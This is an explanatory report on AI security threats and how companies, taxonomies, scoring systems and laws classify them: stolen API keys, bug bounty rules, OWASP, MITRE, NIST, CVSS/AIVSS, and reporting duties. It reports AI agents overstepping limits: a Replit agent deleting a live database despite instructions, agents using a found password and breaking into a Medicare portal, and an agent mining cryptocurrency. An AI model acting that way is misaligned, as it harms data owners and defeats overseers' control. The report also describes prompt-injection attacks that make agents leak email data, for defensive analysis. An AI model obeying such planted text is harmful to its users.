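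Stolen access is most worrying when a developer protects a model by limiting who can use it. A thief with a stolen key to a public model normally faces the same filters as the key's owner. But Anthropic protects Mythos 5.1 partly by restricting access, and a thief could get past that restriction with a key stolen from an approved user.

Hijacked AI systems can also give intruders access to private data. Operation Bizarre Bazaar targeted both AI models and the servers that connect them to tools. Sysdig warns that these servers may be linked to a company's files and databases, so an intruder who came for free computing power could also steal data.

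### Spending limits, unusual use and new keys

A spending limit can prevent most of the loss from stolen keys, even if it can't prevent the theft. MITRE is therefore too pessimistic about stolen keys when it says that preventive controls don't easily stop resource hijacking because the attack abuses features that work as designed.

The Mexican team usually spent about $6 a day. During the theft, it lost an average of about $28 a minute, so an alert set at ten times its normal daily spending would have gone off after about two minutes if the billing data were immediate. Billing data are often delayed, and someone has to be awake to read the alert. A hard limit of $500 a month, which stops the key from working once spending reaches it, would have prevented more than 99% of the loss.

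If a shop's chatbot uses a stolen key with a hard spending limit, the thief can take the chatbot offline by using up the allowance. Giving each program its own key and limit reduces this risk. Unit 42 also advises companies to review every account that can change spending limits, because thieves who take over a developer's account sometimes remove the limits.

Companies can also look for unusual use. Sysdig normally saw attackers make hundreds of requests a day in the accounts it was monitoring, but on July 11, 2024 they made 61,000 in three hours. Other signs are requests from an unfamiliar country or for a model the company has never used. A small business that watches for these signs should notice a large theft quickly, but a company that spends $50,000 a day on AI could easily miss $1,000 of stolen use.

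ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* explains that heavy processor use often reveals cryptocurrency mining but not LLMjacking, the use of stolen access to AI models. A thief with a stolen key runs the models on the provider's machines, so the key owner's computers may be idle while her bill rises. To detect the theft, she has to watch the provider's usage records.

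Key rotation means replacing keys regularly so that stolen ones stop working. If a company changes its keys every 90 days, a thief who steals one at a random time can use it for 45 days on average. At $69,120 a day, that would cost about $3.1 million if nobody noticed. Unit 42 recommends short-lived credentials instead. A credential that expires after an hour would limit the loss to $2,880.

Replacing a leaked key gains nothing if the thief can steal the new one. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes. A company that replaces a leaked key therefore also has to find out how it leaked. If malicious software on a developer's machine copied the old key, it will probably copy the new one too.

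ROME was already running on the chips it used for mining, so key rotation wouldn't have stopped it. The first warning came from the firewall, which flagged traffic that a training server shouldn't have been sending. A rule allowing those servers to contact only approved addresses could have cut the agent off from the mining network, although the agent might still have wasted computing time.

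## How AI companies sort the reports they receive

AI companies learn of many flaws in their products from outside researchers. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all run bug bounties, programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. Each programme's rules define which reports are "in scope", meaning that the company will investigate them and may pay. Because these rules determine which reports can earn money, they have to separate data theft from harmful advice more sharply than most definitions do.

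### Google's rewards for AI flaws

Google announced a reward programme for flaws in its AI products on October 6, 2025. The new programme took over AI reports from an older one for abuse risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. By then, Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for finding AI flaws.

Google's reward depends on what an attack does and which product it affects. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search, the Gemini apps or the core Workspace applications. The same attack on a lesser product, such as AI Studio, earns up to $15,000. Stealing sensitive data also earns up to $15,000, in either kind of product. Bonuses can raise a reward to $30,000.

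Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples. In one, a hidden prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, a prompt injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

Google excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues from its reward programme and asks researchers to report them through the feedback tools inside its products. It says the programme is the wrong format for problems with content because it exists to bring in security flaws and abuse issues. That reason mostly restates the rule, but *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes a fuller explanation from Google's policies, which say that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every one may be infeasible.

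SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections among the exclusions, but this can't mean all of them, since both of Google's examples are prompt injections. Google's 2023 rules suggest which ones qualify. Google accepted injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account, and excluded false or offensive content that users generate in their own sessions. It also excluded any harmful use of an AI product that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer that is already online. Google was therefore using uplift to screen reports well before Anthropic used it to score jailbreaks.

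### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI has run a security bounty since April 2023. By March 2026 it had paid for 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The rules, as they stood in late 2025, exclude getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. OpenAI argues that these aren't separate bugs that it can fix directly, and that dealing with them often takes substantial research. It collects reports of them through a separate form, and its researchers use the reports to improve the model. A problem with content qualifies for the bounty only if it also has a security effect that OpenAI can verify.

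Since March 25, 2026, OpenAI has also run a safety bounty for issues that could cause harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The bounty accepts attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and gets it to leak the victim's data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It also covers ways of evading bans, and agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. Flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty. The two bounty teams can pass reports to each other.

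The 50% rule keeps out flukes and makes reports easy to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in twenty would fail the test, yet a thief who sent it to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail would still steal from about 500 of them.

The safety bounty also excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or facts anyone can find with a search engine. OpenAI runs private campaigns for more dangerous content. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

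The two public bounties have very different maximums. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top safety reward at $7,500. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top security reward to about $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* goes through an example, a flaw in ChatGPT that exposes users' messages. The base reward is $100,000, and OpenAI multiplies it by 1.30 for a recently added feature, 1.15 for a well-written report and another 1.15 for a researcher with a long record:

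$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

A researcher who shows that a hijacked agent can leak someone's messages could therefore earn less than a twentieth as much as one who finds a server flaw that exposes them. Part of the difference is reasonable, because a server flaw may expose every user, while an injection reaches only people whose agents read the planted text. The maximum rewards also exaggerate the gap. In the safety programme's first days, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that its two rewards so far averaged $500, compared with about $591 for recent security rewards.

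### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft's severity table rates a data-stealing prompt injection Critical or Important, depending on whether the victim has to click, but content problems get no severity rating. Microsoft only decides whether each one is in scope, taking into account how detailed the answer is and whether the information was already available. Its eleven categories of content problems range from inappropriate language to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

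Microsoft says this is the arrangement "at this stage", and it needs to change. Reports of a slur and of a usable step towards a nerve agent could both be in scope, and the published system wouldn't rank the nerve agent report first. Microsoft's staff presumably do so anyway, but without a rating, researchers can't predict or dispute how serious Microsoft will consider a report.

Anthropic receives reports through several channels. In May 2026 it closed an older disclosure programme and moved that programme's reports to a public security bounty, according to its announcement on HackerOne, a website that hosts such programmes (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty covers only infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks researchers to email it about jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

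Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays researchers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests, but only if it reveals detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. In July, Anthropic opened another programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5.

The security bounty's rules mention Claude Code's permission prompt, which asks the user before the agent runs a command, but not prompt injection. Anthropic accepts reports of ways around the permission prompt, although it expects to close many as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. But if a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and another program then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers the user responsible. Failures of access controls are therefore in scope, but it is less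 clear how Anthropic would handle a report that a model obeyed a stranger while every access control worked as designed.

| Company | A hijacked agent steals data | Ordinary jailbreak | Jailbreak with dangerous results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI reward programme: up to $15,000 before bonuses | Feedback tools in the product, no reward | The same feedback tools |
| OpenAI | Safety bounty: up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time | Form for model behaviour, no reward | Private campaigns, such as $25,000 for GPT-5 and biology |
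| Microsoft | Security flaw: Critical without a click, Important with one | In or out of scope, no severity | In scope if the information isn't readily available, no severity |
| Anthropic | Unclear unless a flaw in code is involved | Email | Up to $35,000 for biology; separate programme for hacking |

Researchers' use of AI is also changing the rules. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product flaws in its programme for open-source software (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause didn't apply to the AI programme, but it helps explain why companies hesitate to invite jailbreaks, which are much easier to produce than working attacks on a server.

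Google will also start automatically publishing some reports at least 30 days after it fixes the flaw. This applies to reports it receives on or after December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more in its main reward programme. The first should appear in early 2027. If Google does the same for AI flaws, outsiders will be able to see how it classifies real attacks instead of relying on the examples in its rules.

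### Is a jailbreak too hard to fix?

Google and OpenAI say they exclude jailbreaks partly because jailbreaks are hard to fix. That can't be the whole reason, because both companies pay for reports of prompt injections that steal data, and prompt injection may never have a complete cure either.

A better reason to sort data theft separately from jailbreaks is that it harms someone other than the user. It can also be tested without judging how dangerous the stolen file is, because a researcher only has to show that the file moved from one test account to another without permission. To assess a jailbreak, the company needs an expert to decide whether the answer is correct, whether it was already public and whom it would help.

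Even if the model can still be tricked, companies can also repair part of the system around a hijacked agent, for example by closing the channel that carried the data out. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* take a similar approach to features that people can abuse, which Google would normally leave on and make harder to exploit at scale.

Excluding jailbreaks also doesn't mean that harmful content is less serious. Anthropic's top reward for a biological jailbreak is higher than Google's top reward for altering a victim's account, even with Google's bonuses. A company can run a bounty for jailbreaks when it limits the task to a fixed list of questions and has experts to grade the answers. An open bounty for anything bad a chatbot writes would be almost impossible to run.

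### Reporting the four problems with the mailbox agent

Suppose a researcher finds each of the four problems with the mailbox agent and wants to report it.

She starts with the advice on breaking into a neighbour's account. Google would send her to its feedback tools, and OpenAI to its form for model behaviour. Microsoft might accept the report under "malicious uses" if the advice greatly reduced the effort needed and wasn't widely available, so ordinary tips on guessing passwords wouldn't qualify. Anthropic would accept the report by email, or through its programme for hacking-related jailbreaks if she had to defeat Fable 5's filters to get the advice.

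The forwarded tax returns closely match Google's example of the stolen email summary, so she could earn up to $15,000 from Google. Microsoft would presumably rate the flaw Critical, because the victim only asked the agent to do its job and never clicked on the stranger's message. If the victim had to approve the outgoing email first, the rating would drop to Important. OpenAI would consider how often the attack works. The injection that researchers reported against ChatGPT in 2025 succeeded half the time in testing, just enough to qualify under the rule OpenAI introduced a year later.

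OpenAI files this attack under "safety", while Microsoft files it under "security". Google avoids the choice by listing security and abuse rewards in one table and having one panel pay whichever amount is higher. Someone comparing companies by their number of "security vulnerabilities" would count the attack at Microsoft but might miss it at OpenAI, even though the victim's loss is the same. The label matters less to the researcher if the company forwards misdirected reports, as OpenAI does.

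The stolen cloud key isn't a flaw in any of these companies' products, so no bounty applies. Anthropic's rules explicitly exclude account takeovers. The owner of the key needs customer support to cancel it and dispute the bill. OpenAI also has a route for reporting security incidents, separate from its bounty. The researcher would have an ordinary security bug to report only if she found a flaw that had exposed the key or that let the thief do more with it than the owner could.

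The agent that opened a client's files with a colleague's password is the hardest of the four to classify, because no outsider attacked it and it produced no forbidden text.

### What 264 vendors accept

Most AI vendors have much less detailed rules than these four. Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for their rules on reporting flaws. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel, not even an email address for security reports. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make models, about half mentioned AI.

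The researchers then counted which kinds of AI flaw the policies accepted or excluded:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Breach of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |

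The numbers are small, and the last row shows almost nothing about compute hijacking except that few policies address it. The contrast between the top rows and jailbreaking is still clear. Piao and colleagues conclude that vendors are most likely to accept an AI flaw when their policy describes the flaw by the security rule it breaks.

The wording of a report could therefore affect whether a company pays for it. Suppose a researcher finds that a customer can persuade a shop's agent to list other people's orders. If she calls it a jailbreak, she may get a standard reply that jailbreaks are out of scope. She would do better to begin by saying that the agent reveals other people's orders.

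Most of the remaining companies didn't mention AI in their policies, but they may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes a programming agent, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through the agent. Only seven companies had a reporting channel and explicitly refused AI reports. Of the 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

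Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving the vendors that mention AI. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these, misinformation 15% and breaches of privacy 11%. The companies' bounties thus tend to leave out the problems the public hears about most. That may not be a mistake, because the incident database relies heavily on news reports, and a company can quietly fix a security flaw before journalists hear of it. The comparison also covers incidents only up to December 2024 and policies up to August 2025, so it misses Google's AI programme, OpenAI's safety bounty and the break-ins by agents in 2026.

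### Who responds to which threat

Companies say little about who reads these reports. Piao and colleagues call for research on which department receives them, and make a deliberately crude guess that ordinary bugs go to software engineers and AI bugs to data scientists. The reporting channels and the incidents of 2026 suggest a finer division among four kinds of team, though at a small company one person may do all four jobs.

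Security operations staff usually handle data theft. They cancel passwords, block the route the data is leaving by, fix the flaw and work out whose files the thief took. They have to act within hours, often before they know why an agent behaved as it did. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach.

A content safety team deals with harmful outputs by checking whether answers are dangerous, adjusting filters and closing the accounts of people who misuse the model. It can often do this without contacting a victim, because there may not be one yet. In a typical case, Anthropic trained a new filter after Amazon reported a jailbreak.

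Rogue behaviour calls for alignment researchers, who study why a model pursues something its developer didn't intend. They reconstruct what the agent saw, rerun the situation with small changes, and try to correct the cause in training. This can take longer than a security team can wait to close a hole. Anthropic, for example, didn't revise its July explanation of the break-ins during its hacking tests until September.

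Fraud and billing staff handle stolen computing power. They suspend the API key, look for unusual spending and decide who pays. They may never read a prompt, so they need help from the content safety team if the thief was also writing malware.

Two teams that respond to the same event may have conflicting priorities. After the mailbox agent uses a colleague's password, the security team will want to shut the agent down and replace the password immediately. The alignment researchers will want the full log, including everything the model read before it used the password. If the security team wipes the agent's workspace first, nobody may be able to tell whether the agent was misaligned or hijacked. The company should therefore copy the logs before it cleans up, whichever team is in charge.

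### When nobody attacked the agent

A person who sees an agent exceed its authority when no attacker is involved often has no clear place to report it. Google directs alignment issues to product feedback, so a report that an agent stole a password goes to the same channel as complaints about dull answers. Microsoft's severity table describes what an attacker could do, and its content categories mostly describe what a model writes. An agent that logs in as somebody else on its own initiative fits neither, although Microsoft reserves the right to classify unlisted problems at its discretion. Anthropic accepts reports of "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns" by email, which is broad enough to cover such a case, but its security bounty doesn't pay for them.

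OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest to filling the gap. It accepts reports of harmful agent actions that aren't on its list, if the harm is plausible and material. But ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* gives further conditions: an attacker must be able to abuse the issue, OpenAI to address it through clear steps, and the researcher to reproduce it consistently. The first condition, if read strictly, excludes most rogue behaviour. OpenAI may apply it more loosely, since otherwise the entry for other harmful actions would add little to the one for hijacked agents.

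Reproducing the behaviour is just as difficult. If an agent misuses a found password in one task out of 10,000, a researcher would need about 10,000 runs on average to see it once, and she could never reproduce it in 50% of runs. She also may not test the agent on a real company. ITPro reports that any account she uses as a victim must be her own test account. This rule is sensible, but it makes the most serious incidents impossible to demonstrate.

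Whether a bounty should cover such cases is debatable. Paying for reports of rogue behaviour would reward people for provoking it and add to the large number of reports that Google already struggles to handle. An unpaid form that accepts a single log, without proof that the behaviour will happen again, would probably work better. Even one case can prompt a developer to search its own records, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

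The form would have to be open to people who don't use the product. Services Australia had no account with the agent that broke into its Medicare portal, so it couldn't have used a feedback button inside ChatGPT. A website's owner has server logs but not the prompt or the model's name, and may not know which company to contact. Tags on many of the requests to the US Department of Education pointed to OpenAI, but Canada's national archives had no such clear sign of whose agents were searching their records.

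## How threat lists, severity scores and reporting laws draw the lines

Bug bounty rules apply only to the company that writes them, so the same attack can count as "safety" at OpenAI and "security" at Microsoft. Several organisations publish shared schemes for classifying threats to AI systems, and legislators have decided which incidents a company must report. Most of these schemes and laws separate harmful advice from data theft because they are based on an attacker, a technical flaw or a loss of data, although hardly any were designed to make that distinction.

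### The OWASP lists

OWASP keeps separate lists of risks for applications built on language models and for agents. The newest edition of the application list came out in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that its top three risks are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Only one of the ten entries, misinformation, is mainly about the content of an answer, and hate speech and weapons instructions have no entries of their own.

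For this edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with records of thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in the announcement that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency. They agreed less on prompt injection, which came first for the third year in a row despite relatively few recorded cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The low count is weak evidence that injections are rare, because a company may record a successful one only as a data breach.

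The list for agents dates from December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario give real incidents for most of the list's entries. EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email steal data through Microsoft's Copilot, illustrates the top entry, "Agent Goal Hijack". The example for the last entry, "Rogue Agents", is a programming agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, despite an instruction to change nothing. No attacker directed that agent and it ignored a stated limit, so it was also rogue in the narrower sense.

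EchoLeak would fit the other list equally well, as a prompt injection or as a disclosure of sensitive information. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* repeats OWASP's advice to read both lists, since many real incidents could go on either one.

### MITRE's attackers and NIST's goals

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. The July 2026 version has 16 "tactics", which are the aims an attacker pursues at each stage, and under each tactic come the techniques for achieving it. A thief who wants the tax returns in a mailbox might go through four of them:

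1. Reconnaissance: he learns that the user has an agent that reads her mail.
2. Initial Access: he gets his own email, with its hidden instructions, in front of the agent.
3. Collection: the agent gathers the tax returns.
4. Exfiltration: the agent sends them to him.

A security team can go through these steps and check whether it would notice each one. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes playbooks for rehearsing attacks this way, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. ATLAS also labels techniques by maturity, which helps a team distinguish attacks that criminals have used from those that only researchers have tried.

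MITRE's catalogue began with attacks on models, and some of its definitions still reflect that. MITRE introduces Exfiltration as stealing "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system", which doesn't cover a tax return. But the longer description covers any data stolen from a network, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a technique called "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which closely matches the mailbox theft.

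Every tactic in ATLAS describes what "the adversary" is doing, so a rogue agent doesn't fit naturally. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal took several of the steps ATLAS lists, but the agent was the intruder and the portal wasn't an AI system. MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers would be more useful to the portal's owner.

The latest edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker aims to damage a system's availability, its integrity or someone's privacy. For generative AI, it adds misuse as a fourth goal, as Cisco explains.

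NIST (2025) uses the terms availability, integrity and privacy in slightly unfamiliar ways. Corrupting a model's training counts as an attack on availability if accuracy falls across the board, even though the model still answers, and as an attack on integrity if only a few chosen inputs go wrong. In the chapter on predictive models, privacy mostly means secrets about the training data or the model itself. The chapter on generative AI also covers prompt injection and agents, so the stolen tax returns fit under privacy there.

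NIST defines misuse as getting around restrictions that a system's owner has put on its use. This definition treats guardrail bypass as a goal, although it is a means. However, it gives harmful requests a place in a taxonomy that would otherwise have none for them.

| Threat | OWASP list for language models (2026) | OWASP list for agents (December 2025) | MITRE ATLAS (July 2026) | NIST taxonomy (March 2025) |
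|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Misinformation; no entry for hateful or dangerous content | No entry | No tactic, though "Impact" includes harm to outsiders | Misuse, if the user wants to do harm; no entry for bad advice given by mistake |
| Data theft | Sensitive Information Disclosure | No entry of its own; a result of Agent Goal Hijack and others | Exfiltration | Privacy |
| Rogue agent behaviour | Excessive Agency, in part | Rogue Agents | No entry | No entry |
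| Compute hijacking | Unbounded Consumption, in part | No entry | Techniques for running up a victim's costs | Availability, if the owner loses access; otherwise no entry |
| Guardrail bypass | Prompt Injection, which includes jailbreaks | Agent Goal Hijack; Identity and Privilege Abuse | Prompt injection and jailbreak techniques | Misuse; also prompt injection as a type of attack |

Compute hijacking fits the threat lists worst. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the previous edition of its list, covers attackers who flood a service with requests to run up its owner's bill and those who copy a model by querying it. Limits on each customer's requests would stop some of these attackers, but not a thief with a stolen key, whose requests appear to come from a customer.

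### How CVSS scores EchoLeak

Most security teams with hundreds of flaws to fix decide which to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much an attacker could damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 is current, but the official record of EchoLeak uses version 3.1, whose formula is simple enough to work through by hand.

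The record, as GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, reproduces it, contains two scores. NIST's vulnerability database gives 7.5, which is High, and Microsoft gives 9.3, which is Critical. They agree on how easy the attack was: an attacker could carry it out over the internet, without special conditions, an account or a click from the victim. Each of those answers has a fixed value, and together they produce the highest possible figure for exploitability:

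8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

NIST's analysts rated the loss of confidentiality as high, which is worth 0.56, and found no loss of integrity or availability. The impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, 7.5.

Microsoft added a low loss of integrity, worth 0.22, so the combined loss is 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) = 0.66. It also judged that the damage spread beyond the flawed component. This brings in a different formula for impact, which gives 4.72, and multiplies the total by 1.08:

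(3.89 + 4.72) × 1.08 = 9.3

The 1.8-point gap comes entirely from two judgements about the same flaw. It is hard to judge whether the damage "spread" when an AI system is built to search other systems. If Microsoft had not fixed EchoLeak itself, a team that fixes Critical flaws within a day and High ones within a month would have had either a day or a month to fix it, depending on whose score the team used.

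A severity score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. The same record includes a separate statistical forecast of that. In November 2026, 17 months after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, the estimated chance that someone would exploit it in the next 30 days was still about 7%.

### Why a harmful answer scores zero

Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot with one sentence and gets correct instructions for making a nerve agent. The attack is as easy as EchoLeak, so its exploitability is again 3.89. But nobody has read data without permission, altered a system or taken one offline, so all three losses are zero and the impact is 6.42 × 0 = 0. CVSS gives a flaw with no impact a score of 0.0, however easy it is to exploit.

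CVSS can give harmful answers no score or all the same score, but it can't rank them, which is partly why the Frontier Model Forum has a separate scale for jailbreaks. An assessor could argue that overriding the developer's policy is a small loss of integrity, which would make the impact 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41 and the score 5.3, or Medium. But a user who gets the chatbot to write a rude poem has overridden the same policy and would also score 5.3.

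Version 4.0 rates damage to the flawed system and to other systems separately. It also lets an organisation raise a score if a failure could injure people. The injury has to result from a system's loss of integrity or availability, as when an attacker alters an insulin pump's settings, so the nerve agent recipe still scores zero.

CVSS also doesn't measure financial loss. If a thief runs models on a stolen key without using up the quota, this counts as no loss under CVSS, even if the owner gets a bill for $82,000.

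### What AIVSS changes

OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. The latest version, v0.8, is dated March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the premise that the same flaw is worse in an agent that can act on it. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an autonomous agent, which might read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor.

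An assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and rates the agent on ten factors, each 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether it can act without a person's approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions, whether it can take on other identities and whether it can change its own code. The formula is:

AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T] × M

*C* is the CVSS score and *F* is the sum of the ten factors. *T* measures how far attackers have got, from 0.5 if no exploit is known to 1 if attacks are under way. *M* is 1 if the agent has weak protection or none, and falls to 0.67 if it has strong protection.

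In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives people inaccurate results. CVSS rates this at only 2.1, since the attack is difficult and does little direct damage. The assistant scores 6.5 on the ten factors, and *T* is 0.97 because a working demonstration exists:

2.1 + (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1

The flaw's rating has risen from Low to High, mostly because of the agent around it. OWASP concludes that patching the flaw alone would barely lower the risk in such cases, so the owner should restrict the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or requiring more approvals. This is also good advice for the mailbox agent.

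AIVSS's scores are less convincing than the idea behind them. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten worked examples as Critical, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical and none below 7.1. OWASP also tells assessors to treat scores within one band as equal, so a team with these ten problems would have seven sharing the top rank.

An AIVSS score can also fall below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a "floor". A flaw that CVSS rates at 9.4 and AIVSS at 9.9 drops to 6.6 if the agent has strong protection, because AIVSS then multiplies the score by 0.67. OWASP says this multiplier is provisional and that it will adjust it as companies report results.

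Taken literally, the formula also scores a harmful answer, though for the wrong reason. A plain chatbot might score 2.5 on the ten factors, so the nerve agent recipe would rate 10 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 2.4. The same recipe from an agent that scores 6.5 would rate 6.3. A rude poem would get the same two ratings, because AIVSS measures how much an agent could do and doesn't factor in how a reader could use its answer.

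### Which incidents a company must report

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. Because the definition includes accidents, a breach doesn't require an attacker. If an agent emails a client's medical file to the wrong person, that is a breach whether a thief, a mistake or the agent's own initiative caused it.

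The organisation responsible for the data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

The duty to report a break-in falls mainly on the victim, which may know less than the company whose agent broke in. If the Medicare portal had been European and had held patients' records, its operator would have had to report the theft within 72 hours of learning of it. But the operator learned of the breach only because OpenAI wrote to it, 29 days after OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. The 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that delay, because it starts only when the victim learns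 of the breach.

Two newer sets of rules put the duty on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

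- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

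SB 53 covers both harmful advice and rogue behaviour in its definition of catastrophic risk, but only when a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk can come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

It also contains an uplift test, under which information that a model produces doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Because foundation models are excluded as sources, a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that competitors' models would give it too.

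SB 53 helps outsiders whose systems an agent has entered somewhat, because members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state. But the threshold for a critical safety incident is so high that almost none of the known break-ins would qualify.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to report serious incidents involving their most capable models. After learning of a model's involvement, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

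The table applies the three sets of rules to five events, on the assumption that each set covers the company concerned.

| Event | GDPR | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent posts users' pictures on a public site | A breach, if the pictures identify people | No | Possibly, within 15 days, as a breach of fundamental rights law |
| An agent breaks into a portal that holds only statistics | No personal data, so no breach | No | Within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
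| A spy steals a model's weights | Normally no breach | Only if death or injury results | Within 5 days |
| An assistant's encouragement leads to a user's suicide | No breach | No | Within 10 days |
| A thief runs up a bill on a stolen key | No breach, unless the key also opens personal data | No | Probably not |

The code comes closest to covering all four threats, because it starts from the harm and requires only that the model was involved. Its weak point is the word "serious". OpenAI's agent ran commands on a government server but took only file names and statistics, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the breach was serious. If it was, a signatory in OpenAI's position would have had until August 17 to report it, whereas OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10.

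### A break-in that nobody intended

Criminal law is easy to apply when a person uses an agent as a tool to break in, because that person intends the access and knows they have no right to it. This is true of both a thief who plants an instruction in an email and an extortionist who directs a programming agent at a hospital.

Hacking laws leave a gap when an AI agent goes rogue. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a person commits the basic hacking offence by causing a computer to do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Australia's Criminal Code has a similar offence for restricted data. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. An agent isn't a legal person, so prosecutors would need to find the intent and knowledge in a human or, under rules that vary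 by country, in a company.

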